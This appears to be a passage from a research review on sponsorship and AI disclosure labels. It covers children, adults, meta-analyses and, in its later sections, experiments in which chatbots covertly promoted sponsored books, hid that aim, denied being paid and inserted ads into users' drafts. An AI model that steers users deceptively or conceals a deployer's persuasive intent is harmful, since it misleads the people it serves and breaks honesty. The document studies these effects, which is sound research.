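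*Testing the Effectiveness of a Disclosure in Activating Children's Advertising Literacy* (Hoek, Rozendaal and colleagues, 2020) found no effect from a nearly identical label. At a science museum in Amsterdam, 258 children aged 7 to 16 watched a video of a YouTuber visiting a pizza chain and making lunch for a school. Of the children shown the label, 78 percent reported seeing a text, and 71 percent of these picked the right wording from a list, so about 55 percent of those shown the label both noticed a text and identified its wording. That figure may be slightly too high, because 14 percent of the children who saw only a blank black screen also reported a text. The label did not activate advertising literacy, as measured by either a questionnaire or a word-sorting task like the one these researchers used with commercials. Hoek and colleagues suspect that the pizza brand was so prominent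 that the children didn't need a label to recognize the advertising.

The wording of a label may matter more at some ages than at others. *How Age and Disclosures of Sponsored Influencer Videos Affect Adolescents’ Knowledge* reports an experiment with 406 teenagers and a Fanta video. One label stated that the YouTuber "is paid to promote Fanta during this video", and a longer one added "to make you like Fanta". Afterward, 54.5 percent of the teenagers who had the short label could identify it, compared with 48.4 percent of those who had the long one.

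The short label raised advertising recognition among the older teenagers from 3.0 to 4.1 on a six-point scale, and the longer label did no better. The short label did not help the younger teenagers, but the longer one raised their recognition from 3.5 to 4.1 and their understanding of persuasive intent from 3.2 to 3.9. Apparently the younger teenagers needed to be told what the payment implied. However, one of the questions about intent was whether the video was meant to make people like Fanta, so the longer label also supplied an answer. According to the article's abstract, neither label changed intentions to buy Fanta. Only the older teenagers came to think less of the brand and the YouTuber.

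Boerman, Rozendaal and Van Reijmersdal (2023), in *Kijkwijzer icon*, developed pictograms for influencer marketing with children and teenagers, then surveyed 248 minors about what the symbols brought to mind. Three pictograms passed because the minors associated them with advertising, but these had no effect on conceptual or attitudinal literacy in an online experiment with 656 participants. Minors who could connect a symbol with advertising when a researcher asked about it apparently did not use that connection while watching a video.

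### Labels that adults overlook

Adults have more knowledge of advertising for a label to activate, but they still have to see the label. Boerman and van Reijmersdal (2016), in *Informing Consumers about 'Hidden' Advertising*, reviewed 21 studies of adults, some of which recorded how many participants remembered the label. In a study of advertorials, magazine advertisements designed to look like articles, 29 percent remembered it. For brands placed in television programs and films, the figure ranged from 16 to 76 percent. For video news releases, finished segments that companies give to news stations for free, it was 19 percent in one study and 47 percent in another.

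These figures understate how many people saw the labels, since some will have seen one and forgotten it. One experiment avoided this problem by tracking viewers' eyes during a police series. Only 8 percent looked at a "PP" logo (for "product placement"), even though a glance of 80 milliseconds counted. When the label was the sentence "This program contains product placement", 88 percent looked, and when the sentence and the logo appeared together, 94 percent did. Viewers who see the logo may still not understand it. In another of the studies, only 21 percent knew what "PP" meant, although European broadcasters were using it.

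Attention to a label also depends on what else the viewer is doing. Viewers absorbed in a program remembered its label less well, and they remembered labels in the middle or at the end better than those at the beginning. These results fit Campbell and Kirmani's finding that busy people are slow to suspect a motive.

Many adults don't recognize native advertising when it takes the form of an online news article. In *Going Native* (Wojdynski and Evans, 2016), 242 adults read a page with a sponsored article whose label varied in position and wording. Fewer than 8 percent recognized the article as advertising. Participants were more likely to recognize it when the label was in the middle or at the bottom of the page, and when it contained "advertising" or "sponsored" instead of a vaguer phrase. Amazeen and Wojdynski later repeated the test with a national sample of 738 American adults in *Reducing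 Native Advertising Deception*. Fewer than one in ten recognized a labeled article as advertising, and those who did were more likely to be young, educated and reading for information.

Labels seem to add most when the motive isn't already obvious from the source. In *This Post Is Sponsored* (Boerman, Willemsen and Van Der Aa, 2017), adults saw a Facebook advertisement from either the brand or a celebrity, with or without the word "Sponsored". The label affected their use of persuasion knowledge only when a celebrity had posted the advertisement. A brand has an obvious motive for praising its own product, but a celebrity may simply like it. Adults who recognized the advertising also distrusted the post more and were less inclined to like or share it.

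### What labels change on average

*A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Disclosing Sponsored Content* (Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues, 2020) is the most complete summary of this research, combining 61 papers with a total of 278,791 participants. It reports each effect as a correlation, *r*, between the presence of a label and a given response. The last column of the table converts these correlations into standardized mean differences, assuming that the groups with and without a label were the same size.

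| Response | *r* | Approximate *d* |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizing the content as advertising | 0.255 | 0.53 |
| Understanding its persuasive intent | 0.257 | 0.53 |
| Resistance, such as skepticism or critical thoughts | 0.110 | 0.22 |
| Credibility of the message or its source | -0.132 | -0.27 |
| Attitude toward the brand | -0.108 | -0.22 |
| Intention to buy or otherwise favor the brand | -0.023 (not significant) | -0.05 |

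On average, labels have a medium effect on what people know about the content and a small effect on what they think of the brand. Their effect on what people intend to do is close to zero, an estimate based on 19 data sets and more than 137,000 people. Labels therefore work fairly well for informing the public, but there is little evidence that they prevent purchases.

The average also combines very different results for adults and minors. Labels improved advertising recognition among adults (*r* = 0.300) but hardly at all among children and teenagers (0.019). Labels therefore seem to help minors less, even though minors know less about advertising. They also slightly lowered adults' opinion of the brand, but not minors'. Only 10 of the 50 estimates for recognition came from minors, so the figure for them is imprecise, but it fits the mixed results from games and videos.

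Eisend and colleagues also found that labels containing the word "advertising" had about twice the effect of other labels on recognition (0.418 against 0.204). Labels that mentioned the persuasive intent had about twice the effect of other labels on understanding that intent (0.449 against 0.203). The effect on recognition was nearly twice as large in studies where all participants were aware of the label as in other studies (0.396 against 0.209).

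Timing made the most difference to what people thought of the brand. A label shown after the sponsored content had a fairly strong negative effect on brand attitude (-0.348), while labels at other times had almost none (-0.048). Individual experiments disagree. Boerman, van Reijmersdal and Neijens found in 2014 that a label before or during a program lowered brand attitudes more, because viewers then had time to think critically. Campbell, Mohr and Verlegh found in 2013 that a label afterward lowered them more. They argued that viewers who see a label beforehand become distracted by the program and forget to resist, while those who see it afterward adjust their opinion immediately. The average supports Campbell and her colleagues. A late label is useful to someone judging a brand from a film, but not to a shopper who has already bought the product.

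These comparisons are less reliable than the average effects because they are mostly between different studies, which may also have differed in product, audience or medium. The researchers tested 18 characteristics against up to six responses each, so a few of the differences probably arose by chance. The figure for labels that mention intent is based on only six estimates, but the difference is large enough that chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

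To explain why labels have these effects, the researchers fitted a path model, which assumes a causal order and uses correlations to estimate the strength of each link while holding the others constant. The assumed order ran from the label to recognition, then to understanding, and then to memory and attitude, with resistance and credibility in between. People who recognized the content as advertising were more likely to recall the brand (a total effect of 0.363) but liked it about as much as other people did (-0.023). People who understood the persuasive intent liked the brand less (-0.326) but were hardly more likely to recall it (0.054).

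Suppose a woman watches a television host use a Samsung phone. If a label makes her think "this is advertising", she pays attention to the phone and remembers the name. If she also thinks "they want me to like Samsung", she has a reason to discount what she saw. A label that only helps people recognize advertising could therefore benefit the advertiser, because people would remember the brand and like it no less. The same difference may matter when a chatbot's deployer chooses between a sponsorship label and an intent disclosure.

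The model fits the data well, but a model with some of the links reversed might also fit well. Researchers randomly assigned only the labels, so the direction of the other links is uncertain. For example, people who already dislike a brand may be quicker to suspect its motives, which would also produce a negative link between understanding and liking. Several of the model's correlations also come from only three or four estimates.

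An experiment that varied the wording of the label gives the idea less support. As Boerman and van Reijmersdal describe it, Dekker and van Reijmersdal showed some viewers of a television program a label that only named Samsung as the source, and showed others a label saying that "Samsung is trying to influence you" and that the view was therefore one-sided. Overall, neither label changed viewers' attitudes toward the brand or their acceptance of its claims, though both affected certain groups of viewers. Stating the intent explicitly seems to help people understand it, but it doesn't reliably change what they think of the product.

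### How disclosure can backfire

A label that names the brand gives it an extra mention. In the meta-analysis, such labels made people more likely to recall the brand (*r* = 0.319), while labels without the name did not (*r* = -0.040). Eisend and colleagues conclude that labeled sponsored content suits new brands, for which being remembered matters more than being liked.

The label also helped the advertiser in the fish stick experiment, which tested children. About 79 percent of the children whose video had the label recalled the brand, compared with 56 percent of those whose video had none. The published comparison shows a larger gap because it includes only the labeled group's children who recalled the label, 93 percent of whom recalled the brand. The researchers counted a child as recalling the label if the child's description mentioned the brand, so children who remembered the brand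 were more likely to be in that group.

Not every measure of memory shows this. Campbell, Mohr and Verlegh asked people to list the brands that came to mind in a product category, and people who had seen a label were less likely to mention the promoted brand. People may leave out a brand they remember because they don't want the promotion to influence their answer.

Disclosure can also make a source seem more trustworthy. In an experiment by Carr and Hayes that Boerman and van Reijmersdal review, readers found a blogger most credible when the blogger openly acknowledged compensation from a company, and least credible after a vague statement that the blog accepted sponsorship and that this might influence its content. Even a statement that the blog had no sponsors made readers suspicious. In a study of video news releases by Nelson and Park, viewers who remembered the label found the story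 more credible than those who didn't, apparently because they were relieved that the company had supplied the material for free. Readers are right to trust candid bloggers more if those bloggers are also more honest about products, but a blogger can disclose a payment and still exaggerate a product's merits.

All of these experiments hold the message constant and change only the label. In real life, an adviser knows about the disclosure and may change the advice because of it. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested this. Participants saw a jar of coins briefly and from a distance, then estimated its value, earning more for accurate estimates. Each received a suggestion from an adviser who had examined the jar up close. Advisers who earned more when the participant's estimate was accurate suggested about $16 on average. Those who earned more when it was high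 suggested about $20, and about $24 when they knew the participant would learn of this conflict of interest.

The people making the estimates discounted advice from an adviser with a disclosed conflict, but not enough to offset the greater exaggeration. They earned less than people who didn't know about the conflict, while the advisers earned more. Cain and his colleagues gave two reasons for the advisers' behavior. Advisers who expect others to discount their advice have an incentive to exaggerate to compensate, and those who have warned people about the conflict may feel less obliged to be honest.

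*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), by the same researchers, found further evidence for both reasons. It also found a partial remedy. People discounted biased advice more adequately when they could compare it directly with unbiased advice, but a shopper who sees one recommendation at a time can't make that comparison.

Other researchers have not always found this harm. *Disclosing Advisor's Interests Neither Hurts nor Helps*, a 2013 article by Ismayilov and Potters, reports an experiment in which deceptive advice and mistrust were about as common with disclosure as without it, and advisers did not consider deception more acceptable after disclosing. These advisers played a different game for different rewards, so the two results can both be right. Together they suggest that disclosure sometimes, but not always, makes advice worse.

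Disclosure can improve advice when advisers are able to avoid the conflict. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to accept an incentive that would bias them. Advisers who would have to disclose the incentive turned it down more often, so their advice was less biased. A rule requiring a shop to reveal that its chatbot favors one brand might similarly persuade some shops not to favor any. If a shop still takes a brand's money, its customers have to allow for the chatbot's bias themselves.

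## Shopping experiments with chatbots that promote products

Customers can correct for a chatbot's bias only if they notice it, and even then they may follow its advice. Salvi and colleagues built an online bookshop to study both problems.

### A bookshop with random sponsors

In January and February 2026, 2,012 Americans who regularly read eBooks used the shop to choose one book, which they expected to receive afterward. The catalog held 5,495 well-liked titles from Goodreads, a site where readers rate books. Whenever the shop showed books, its software treated a random fifth of them as sponsored. Sponsored books were therefore about as good as the others on average, and a reader unaffected by the promotion would choose one about 20 percent of the time.

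Participants used one of five versions of the shop:

| Group | What the shop did | Chose a sponsored book |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Listed sponsored books first, unmarked, on an ordinary results page | 22.4% |
| Chat placement | Had a chatbot show five books, the sponsored one first, with the catalog's own descriptions | 26.8% |
| Persuasion | Had the chatbot write the descriptions and push the sponsored book, without admitting it | 61.2% |
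| Labeled persuasion | Had the chatbot push the sponsored book, but forewarned people that it would promote some products and marked these "Sponsored" | 55.5% |
| Concealed persuasion | Had the chatbot push the sponsored book without raising suspicion | 40.7% |

Each chatbot ran on one of five models, assigned at random. Three were American (OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro) and two were Chinese (DeepSeek v3.2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 235b).

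Replacing the search page with a chatbot made little difference by itself, and the 4.4-point gap between the search and chat placement groups could easily be due to chance. Instructing the chatbot to persuade made a very large difference. Judging by the chat placement group, about 73 of every 100 readers would have chosen an unsponsored book if the chatbot had described all the books neutrally. Persuasion led about 34 of those 73 to choose a sponsored book instead.

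The forewarning and labels reduced sponsored choices by 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The 95 percent confidence interval, which the researchers widened to account for ten comparisons, runs from a reduction of 15.2 points to an increase of 3.8. The forewarning and labels may still have helped somewhat, because the researchers had recruited enough people to detect a difference of about 10 points and could have missed a smaller one. But even with a 15.2-point reduction, about 46 percent of readers would still have chosen a sponsored book.

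The labeled and concealed groups also took part about two weeks after the other three, so who saw labels was not entirely random. This probably matters little, because the researchers recruited everyone from the same website in the same way. The result also fits the meta-analysis by Eisend and colleagues, in which sponsorship labels had almost no effect on people's intention to buy. A "Sponsored" label gives people less information than the intent disclosure that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested. That disclosure did reduce a chatbot's influence, but on policy opinions rather than purchases.

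### How the models steered readers

To find out how the chatbots persuaded people, the researchers listed eleven strategies and used three other models to detect them in all 1,207 conversations from the three persuasion groups. They counted a strategy as present only if all three models detected it, and checked a sample against their own judgments.

In the persuasion group, the chatbots used superlatives or emotional language for nearly every sponsored book and almost never for the others. They were 65 percentage points more likely to tie a sponsored book to the reader's stated tastes, and 43 points more likely to make favorable claims about its reception that nobody could verify from the catalog. The chatbots were also 55 points more likely to attach a caveat to an unsponsored book and 42 points more likely to describe it flatly. Falsehoods, such as an inflated rating, were rare. For example,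 if a reader asked for a slow-burn romance, a chatbot might present the sponsored novel as exactly what the reader described, then call another one well written but add that some readers found it slow.

Readers were more likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot directed more of its caveats and flat descriptions at the other books. Personalization was more weakly linked to their choices, and Salvi and colleagues detected no link with enthusiastic praise. They conclude that the chatbots persuaded more by diminishing the alternatives than by promoting the sponsored book. That may be right, but almost every sponsored book received enthusiastic praise, so the data provide little evidence of what would have happened without it. The chatbots also chose their strategies during the conversation, so undecided readers may have prompted more caveats and been easier to persuade anyway.

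If much of the persuasion comes from caveats about the other four books, this could help explain why the labels had so little effect, since a label marks only the promoted book.

The labels did not change how much the models promoted the books. Human advisers in the coin-jar experiment by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore exaggerated more when they knew that others would learn of their conflict of interest, but the models used nearly the same strategies with labels as without. The one exception was that some chatbots presented sponsorship as a sign of quality, which was never true because the software had picked the sponsored books at random.

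### Who noticed the promotion

After choosing a book, participants answered a yes-or-no question about whether they had noticed "any bias" in the recommendations. Those who said yes then marked the books they thought the shop had favored. Each person's score was the share of their marked books that were sponsored, and anyone who reported no bias scored zero.

| Group | Reported bias | Share of their marked books that were sponsored | Average detection score |
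|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 11.7% | 24.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat placement | 10.7% | 37.6% | 3.6% |
| Persuasion | 22.3% | 80.1% | 17.9% |
| Labeled persuasion | 39.9% | 87.3% | 35.1% |
| Concealed persuasion | 14.6% | 68.0% | 9.5% |

The score of 17.9 percent in the persuasion group is easy to misread. It is lower than the 20 percent that someone would get by marking books at random, which might suggest that people had no idea which books the chatbot favored. In fact the score combines two very different numbers. Of the people in this group, 22.3 percent noticed bias, and 80.1 percent of the books they marked were sponsored. Multiplying the two gives 0.223 × 0.801 = 0.179, or 17.9 percent. (The other rows don't all multiply out exactly, because the researchers averaged each column over the five models separately.)

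If everyone who noticed bias had marked only sponsored books, the score would have risen to just 22.3 percent. If everyone had noticed bias and marked books as accurately as the people who did notice it, the score would have been 80.1 percent. The low score therefore comes almost entirely from people who didn't notice bias, or at least didn't report it.

Some people report bias regardless of what they are shown. About one in nine did so in the search and chat placement groups, and they identified sponsored books not much better than by guessing. Only slightly more people reported bias in the concealed group, but two-thirds of the books they marked were sponsored, so many of them had noticed real bias.

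The question may have missed people who were aware of the promotion. In the labeled group, 60 percent reported no bias, even though the researchers had told them beforehand that the chatbot would promote some products. Some may not have connected the labels with the chatbot's arguments, as Salvi and colleagues suspect. Others may have known that the chatbot was promoting books but not considered it biased, since the shop had been open about it. Others may have suspected something too vaguely to report it, and the scoring does not distinguish them from people who suspected nothing.

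The question could also have exaggerated how watchful people were. Participants answered it after they had chosen, and it may have led some to think about bias for the first time. Someone who realized only then that the chatbot had pushed one thriller unusually hard would count as having detected the promotion, even though it was too late to affect their choice.

### When people know that the chatbot works for a seller

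Participants noticed the persuasion much more often in an earlier experiment, reported in *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024). In January 2024, 528 people in Britain talked to a shopping assistant based on GPT-4 about two Haruki Murakami novels, then said which they would buy. The researchers instructed the assistant to promote one of the novels without lying, and varied which one. Despite the article's title, 61 percent of participants said afterward that the assistant had tried to influence them, and 96 percent of these correctly named the book it had promoted.

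Several things may explain the difference. Werner and colleagues had told participants at the start that the assistant served a seller who preferred to sell certain books, which may have activated participants' persuasion knowledge. The steering was also easier to see because there were only two books and the assistant mentioned one far more often. The question asked more directly about attempts to influence the person's choice, rather than about "bias". Participants also earned a bonus for the right answer, which was always yes. No group talked to a neutral assistant, so it is unclear how many people would have said yes without any steering, though people who were only guessing would have named the right book just half the time.

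The statement about the seller is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Salvi's labeled group received a similar forewarning and only 40 percent reported bias. The number of books and the wording of the question probably mattered too. A claim such as "most people can't tell when a chatbot is steering them" depends heavily on what researchers told people beforehand and how they asked.

Noticing the steering did not protect Werner's participants very well. Overall, about 36 percent of people would have chosen the other novel if the assistant had promoted it instead. The effect was somewhat weaker, but still clear, among those who noticed. They may have recognized the sales pitch and found it useful, as some shoppers do with human salespeople. Or the assistant may have pushed harder in some conversations, which made its aim more obvious but also made its pitch more effective. Because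 the researchers could not randomly assign noticing, the experiment doesn't show how much the people who noticed would have been swayed if they hadn't.

### What concealment costs the deployer

Deployers that want to hide a chatbot's persuasive intent have to accept less persuasion. In Salvi's experiment, telling the chatbot to avoid suspicion roughly halved detection, but it also lowered the share of sponsored choices from 61.2 to 40.7 percent. The share in the chat placement group was 26.8 percent, so concealment eliminated about three-fifths of the increase over that group.

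The chatbots in the concealed group personalized their praise less and added fewer caveats to unsponsored books. Flat descriptions dropped most sharply. Salvi and colleagues treat this as the models' own way of being subtle, but the models had been instructed to write descriptions of similar length, so part of the change came from following instructions. Differences in wording and length account statistically for over 90 percent of the gap in persuasion between the two groups.

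Given these figures, a shop that cared only about sales would have little reason to conceal its promotion, since more than three-quarters of readers reported no bias even when the chatbot promoted books aggressively. Concealment would make more sense for a shop worried about its reputation. The chatbot that concealed its promotion still sold sponsored books to far more people than the search page did, and fewer than one person in ten could identify which books it had favored.

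### Giving the book back

The researchers first offered each participant a dollar in place of the chosen book. Between 30 and 39 percent in each group kept the book, with no significant differences between groups. The researchers then explained the experiment, showed which books were sponsored, and let everyone decide again. The share who kept their book fell by about 5 points in each of the three persuasion groups and by 3.2 points in the chat placement group. In the search group it fell by 1.2 points, which could be due to chance.

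Salvi and colleagues describe these drops as modest, but most participants had already taken the dollar and had no book to give up. In the persuasion group, 26 of the about 152 people who had kept their book (17 percent) changed their minds, compared with 10 of about 133 (8 percent) in the search group. A substantial minority of those who cared enough to keep the book evidently objected to how the chatbot had sold it to them.

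People who saw labels gave up their books about as often as people who didn't, even though they had known all along which books were sponsored. The researchers infer that people learned something from the explanation afterward that they had not learned from the labels. But the explanation also presented the experiment as a study of manipulation, which could make people want to reject their books regardless of what they had known.

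Participants had little at stake in their choices. Nearly two-thirds preferred a dollar to the book they had chosen, although books in the catalog cost $7.40 on average. Salvi and colleagues argue that the chatbots created "genuine conviction", because people who had been persuaded kept their books as often as anyone else. That result shows that persuasion left people no less attached to their choices, but it is weak evidence of conviction because most people in every group gave up their book for a small fraction of its price.

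The sponsored novel was chosen at random from the catalog's five closest matches to the reader's request, so a reader who knew none of the five and had no strong preference among them lost little by taking the chatbot's recommendation. Readers in the persuasion group were about as confident as those in the search group that their book would suit them, and they rated the shopping experience more highly. The experiment therefore shows that chatbots can redirect choices, but not that the redirected readers ended up worse off. In a real shop, the sponsored product might be more expensive or less suitable, and someone choosing a laptop or a pension would have more reason to look for faults in the advice.

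Such a buyer would also have more ways to check the chatbot's advice. The researchers asked participants not to look the books up elsewhere, which ruled out the most obvious defense against a biased adviser. The session took about 11 minutes, so no one could learn from a disappointing book that the chatbot's praise was unreliable. However, all participants had signed up to a pool for studies that may involve deception, so they may have been warier than ordinary shoppers.

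The results may also not carry over to other models. Within the persuasion group, the share who chose a sponsored book ranged from 47.6 percent with GPT-5.2 to 67.9 percent with Claude Opus 4.5. With only about 80 people per model, no difference between models was significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. Newer models have replaced all five, and they could be more persuasive or less willing to promote products covertly. The instructions for unlabeled persuasion also told the models that participants had agreed to be deceived. A shop could falsely tell a model the same thing, but nobody tested how the models would behave without that statement.

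### Brands in everyday answers

People in an online bookshop know that someone wants to sell them a book, but many chatbot conversations have nothing to do with shopping, and promotion may be harder to recognize there. In *GenAI Advertising* (2024), later retitled *Ads that Talk Back*, Tang, Sun and colleagues placed brands in answers to everyday requests.

The researchers built a website that looked like ChatGPT and told 179 Americans that the study was about the chatbot's personality. Participants used it for tasks such as writing a story, planning meals or drafting a cover letter. The software identified the topic of each request, built a profile of the user from earlier messages, and picked a relevant product for the model to work into its answer. One group saw no ads, another saw unlabeled ads, and a third saw ads with a small blue "Sponsored" link in the bottom right corner of the answer.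 Half of each group used GPT-4o and the rest used the older GPT-3.5.

Tang and colleagues report that 49 percent of participants noticed no advertisements despite the disclosure. That figure appears to refer to the link, which 29 people in the labeled groups said they had missed. Depending on the group, between 67 and 88 percent of those who received advertising recalled products or brands in the answers, but many didn't think of them as advertising. One participant who saw Coursera and LinkedIn assumed that the chatbot mentioned them because they were popular and trustworthy. Tang and Shin (2026) titled a later article for general readers *You probably wouldn’t notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads*, but it would be more exact to say that people notice the brand and find an innocent explanation for it.

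Such explanations are reasonable. A chatbot without a sponsor would also mention Coursera to someone who wanted to learn a skill, so the name alone is poor evidence of advertising. A soda can in a film is similarly ambiguous, but a viewer may know that companies pay for such placements. In 2024, few people had experience with paid placements in a chatbot's answers.

With GPT-4o, participants rated the chatbot as more credible and helpful when it inserted unlabeled advertising than when it inserted none. Some mistook the product links for references, which made the answers look better researched. Ratings were lower when the "Sponsored" link appeared. Each group had only about 30 people, so these differences are uncertain. The study also did not measure whether anyone bought or chose anything. Participants who received unlabeled advertising from GPT-3.5 felt the most negative about the products,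 so advertising may put people off when it is clumsy but not when it is fluent.

Sometimes the promotion ended up in text written in the user's voice. One participant's draft cover letter for a teaching job included a sentence about creating "visually engaging classroom materials" with Canva, a design tool, so sending the letter would have advertised Canva to a prospective employer.

Participants who became suspicious usually raised it with the chatbot. Only four clicked on the "Sponsored" link, while about 18 typed a question or complaint about the advertising, such as "are you a spokesbot". Asking sometimes works with a human salesperson, but the chatbot's answer depends on the same deployer's instructions as its recommendations. One participant asked whether the chatbot was being paid to advertise, and it said no. In Salvi's unlabeled persuasion groups, the instructions expressly forbade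 the chatbot to admit that it was promoting anything.

### Where people prefer to see the advertisement

Companies will presumably adjust advertising in chatbots according to how users react. In *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined one such adjustment, the placement of the advertisement. They took 258 conversations and inserted the same short advertisement before the answer, early in it, late in it or after it. Raters compared these versions two at a time, once with the advertisement marked as sponsored and once with it unmarked. They answered six questions about each pair, including which advertisement was easier to notice and which version they preferred overall, for a total of 18,576 judgments.

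Raters generally preferred positions where the advertisement was harder to notice. A company that places unlabeled advertisements where users like the answers best could therefore end up hiding them, even without meaning to deceive anyone. When the advertisement was labeled, raters' preferences shifted toward placing it at the end of the answer. The raters knew they were comparing advertisements, so their judgments don't show how many people would notice one in everyday use.

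Ai and colleagues also asked eight leading models to make the same comparisons. Even the most consistent ones reversed about a quarter of their decisions when the two versions swapped places, and the models' preferences differed systematically from people's. A company that used a model to test its ads would get a poor idea of how users see them.

In all of these comparisons, the answer stayed the same and only the advertisement moved. The Reuters Institute's *Advertising was always going to come for AI chatbots* describes OpenAI's proposed format for ChatGPT, which also keeps advertising in a separate block marked "Sponsored". Users can skip such a block, but Salvi's chatbots did much of their steering in the descriptions of unsponsored books, which readers could not skip without also losing the advice.

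## Opinion experiments that disclose the AI or its purpose

Researchers have tested notices that identify the speaker as an AI and notices that reveal what it is trying to do. They usually measure people's opinions before and after they read a message or talk to a chatbot. A notice might protect people better in these political conversations than in a shop, because someone who distrusts a chatbot's arguments can keep the opinion they had, whereas a shopper choosing a book still has to pick one.

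### Labels that identify the AI

In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) had 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message in favor of one of four policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. The researchers told some participants that an "expert AI model" wrote the message, told others that a human policy expert wrote it, and told the rest nothing about the author.

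On average, the messages moved people's views by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale, and the labels made no significant difference. Messages with the AI label moved people 0.11 points more than unlabeled ones, with a 95 percent confidence interval from -1.73 to 1.96. The label is therefore unlikely to have removed more than about 18 percent of the messages' effect (1.73 / 9.74).

Of the people who saw a label, 92 percent believed what it said about the author. About 95 percent of those who saw the AI label thought that an AI had written the message, compared with only 31 percent of those who saw no label, so many people learned this from the label. Learning it didn't make the message less convincing. The word "expert" in the label may have reassured them, and a legally required label would probably be less flattering. The messages also relied on facts and logic, and the researchers had corrected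 the factual errors, so readers had little reason to care who had written them.

*Labeling AI-generated media online* reports two experiments in which labels on posts with AI-generated images lowered belief in the posts' claims by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. Images differ from written arguments in that a picture of a flooded street is evidence of a flood only if it is a real photograph, whereas an argument for paying student athletes can be just as good if an AI wrote it.

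Knowing that the speaker is an AI also seems to make little difference in most conversations. In Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, 955 people described a conspiracy theory or another belief that experts reject, and a chatbot argued against it for two rounds. The researchers introduced the chatbot either as an AI or as an "expert". Confidence in the belief fell by about 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 points for other beliefs, with no significant difference between the two introductions. Judging by the comments afterward from people introduced to an "expert", 45 percent clearly took it for a human, 21 percent suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell.

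Boissin and colleagues also report a Bayes factor, which measures how much better one model predicts the data than another. It favored a model without any effect of the introduction or of the chatbot's tone by about 518,000 to 1. But the other model had six additional terms. If each had contributed equally to that ratio, the factor for each would be about 9, which is only moderate evidence against including it.

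*Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) reports a different result from 554 Americans and Britons who viewed the COVID-19 vaccine negatively and believed a pandemic-related conspiracy theory. Their confidence in the theory fell by about 7 points when they knew they were arguing with an AI, and by about 13 when they believed they were talking to a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. To make these identities believable, the researchers added delays and spelling mistakes and ran the study only during office hours.

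That comparison leaves out 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, and such people may be harder to persuade in general. If none of the 87 had changed their minds at all, the average drop with the human label would have been about 9 points instead of 13. Excluding them could therefore explain much of the gap, but probably not all of it. Ballot and colleagues suggest that people have become warier of chatbots since the earlier study, or care more about the source when the subject is their health.

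If they are right, an AI label could matter when a chatbot would otherwise pass for a person, as "Emma" on the car dealer's website might, but it would matter much less to people who already know the chatbot is an AI.

### A card that quotes the chatbot's instructions

In the last week of July 2026, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested a disclosure that identified the AI and one that stated its intent. A few days later, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act began requiring companies to tell users when they are talking to an AI.

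Each of their 1,500 British participants rated one of 60 policies, such as a flat tax rate, talked for two to six rounds with a chatbot that argued for it, and then rated the policy again. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-terra and had the same instructions for everyone. Its server had no record of which notice a participant had seen, so the chatbot couldn't adapt its arguments to the notice.

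The control group saw a plain chat window. A second group first saw a card with the European Commission's "AI generated" badge and a sentence explaining that their partner was a chatbot, not a person. A banner repeated this throughout the chat. The third group saw the same card with added text, which said that the chatbot "is instructed to change your opinion" and had instructions to hide this aim. The card also named the policy the chatbot would argue for, quoted the first part of the chatbot's instructions word for word, and explained that it would use facts, data and expert opinions. Their banner repeated that the chatbot would try to change their opinion.

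Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points in the control group, 13.1 points with the AI-identity disclosure, and 6.3 points with the intent disclosure.

The first two groups had nearly identical results, but the study might have been too small to detect a difference, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr ran an equivalence test. Before collecting data, they decided to treat effects smaller than 3.7 points in either direction as practically equivalent to none. They then tested, at the 5 percent level, whether they could rule out a reduction of 3.7 points or more and whether they could rule out an increase that large. Both are ruled out if the 90 percent confidence interval lies entirely between -3.7 and 3.7. After adjustment for participants' initial opinions, the AI-identity disclosure changed persuasion by 0.06 points, with an interval from -1.97 to 2.08, well within those limits.

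The 3.7-point limit is debatable, because it is more than a quarter of the chatbot's effect, and a regulator might well care about a reduction that large. But the interval is narrower than the limits, and the largest reduction it includes is about 2 points, or 16 percent of the effect.

Of the participants who saw the label, 98 percent remembered it, so they had noticed it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest that it added nothing because 98 to 99 percent of people in every group knew they were talking to an AI. Almost 30 percent of the control group said they remembered a label, though they hadn't been shown one. Their explanation probably holds for a chat, but Gallegos and colleagues found no effect even among readers who hadn't known that an AI wrote the text. An AI label might therefore do little to change how persuasive a chatbot's political arguments are, even if fewer people knew they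 were talking to an AI.

The intent disclosure gave people new information relevant to judging the arguments. People who read it scored 0.71 points higher on a 7-point scale of persuasion knowledge than the AI-identity group. They also silently argued back more and found the conversation more manipulative, but weren't significantly angrier.

The increase in persuasion knowledge may partly show that participants had read the card, as with Olec's warning about untrue commercials. The scale measured whether they thought the chatbot was trying to influence their opinion and whether they could tell which strategies it was using, and the card had just given them both answers. Their chat messages are stronger evidence. About 15 percent of those who saw the intent disclosure expressed disagreement in plain terms such as "not convinced", compared with about 7 percent in each of the other groups.

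Of the people shown the intent disclosure, 79 percent recalled it afterward; the rest had forgotten it or never taken it in. To estimate its effect on the people who took it in, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr divided the card's average effect by how much the card raised the share of people who reported seeing such a disclosure. This gives a reduction of about 8.6 points, assuming the card had no effect on anyone else.

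### What the halving depends on

The intent disclosure combined the chatbot's aim, its method, its instruction to hide the aim, and an excerpt from its instructions, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr can't tell which of these mattered. A person might read only the first line and become wary, or might be most bothered that the chatbot was told to hide its aim.

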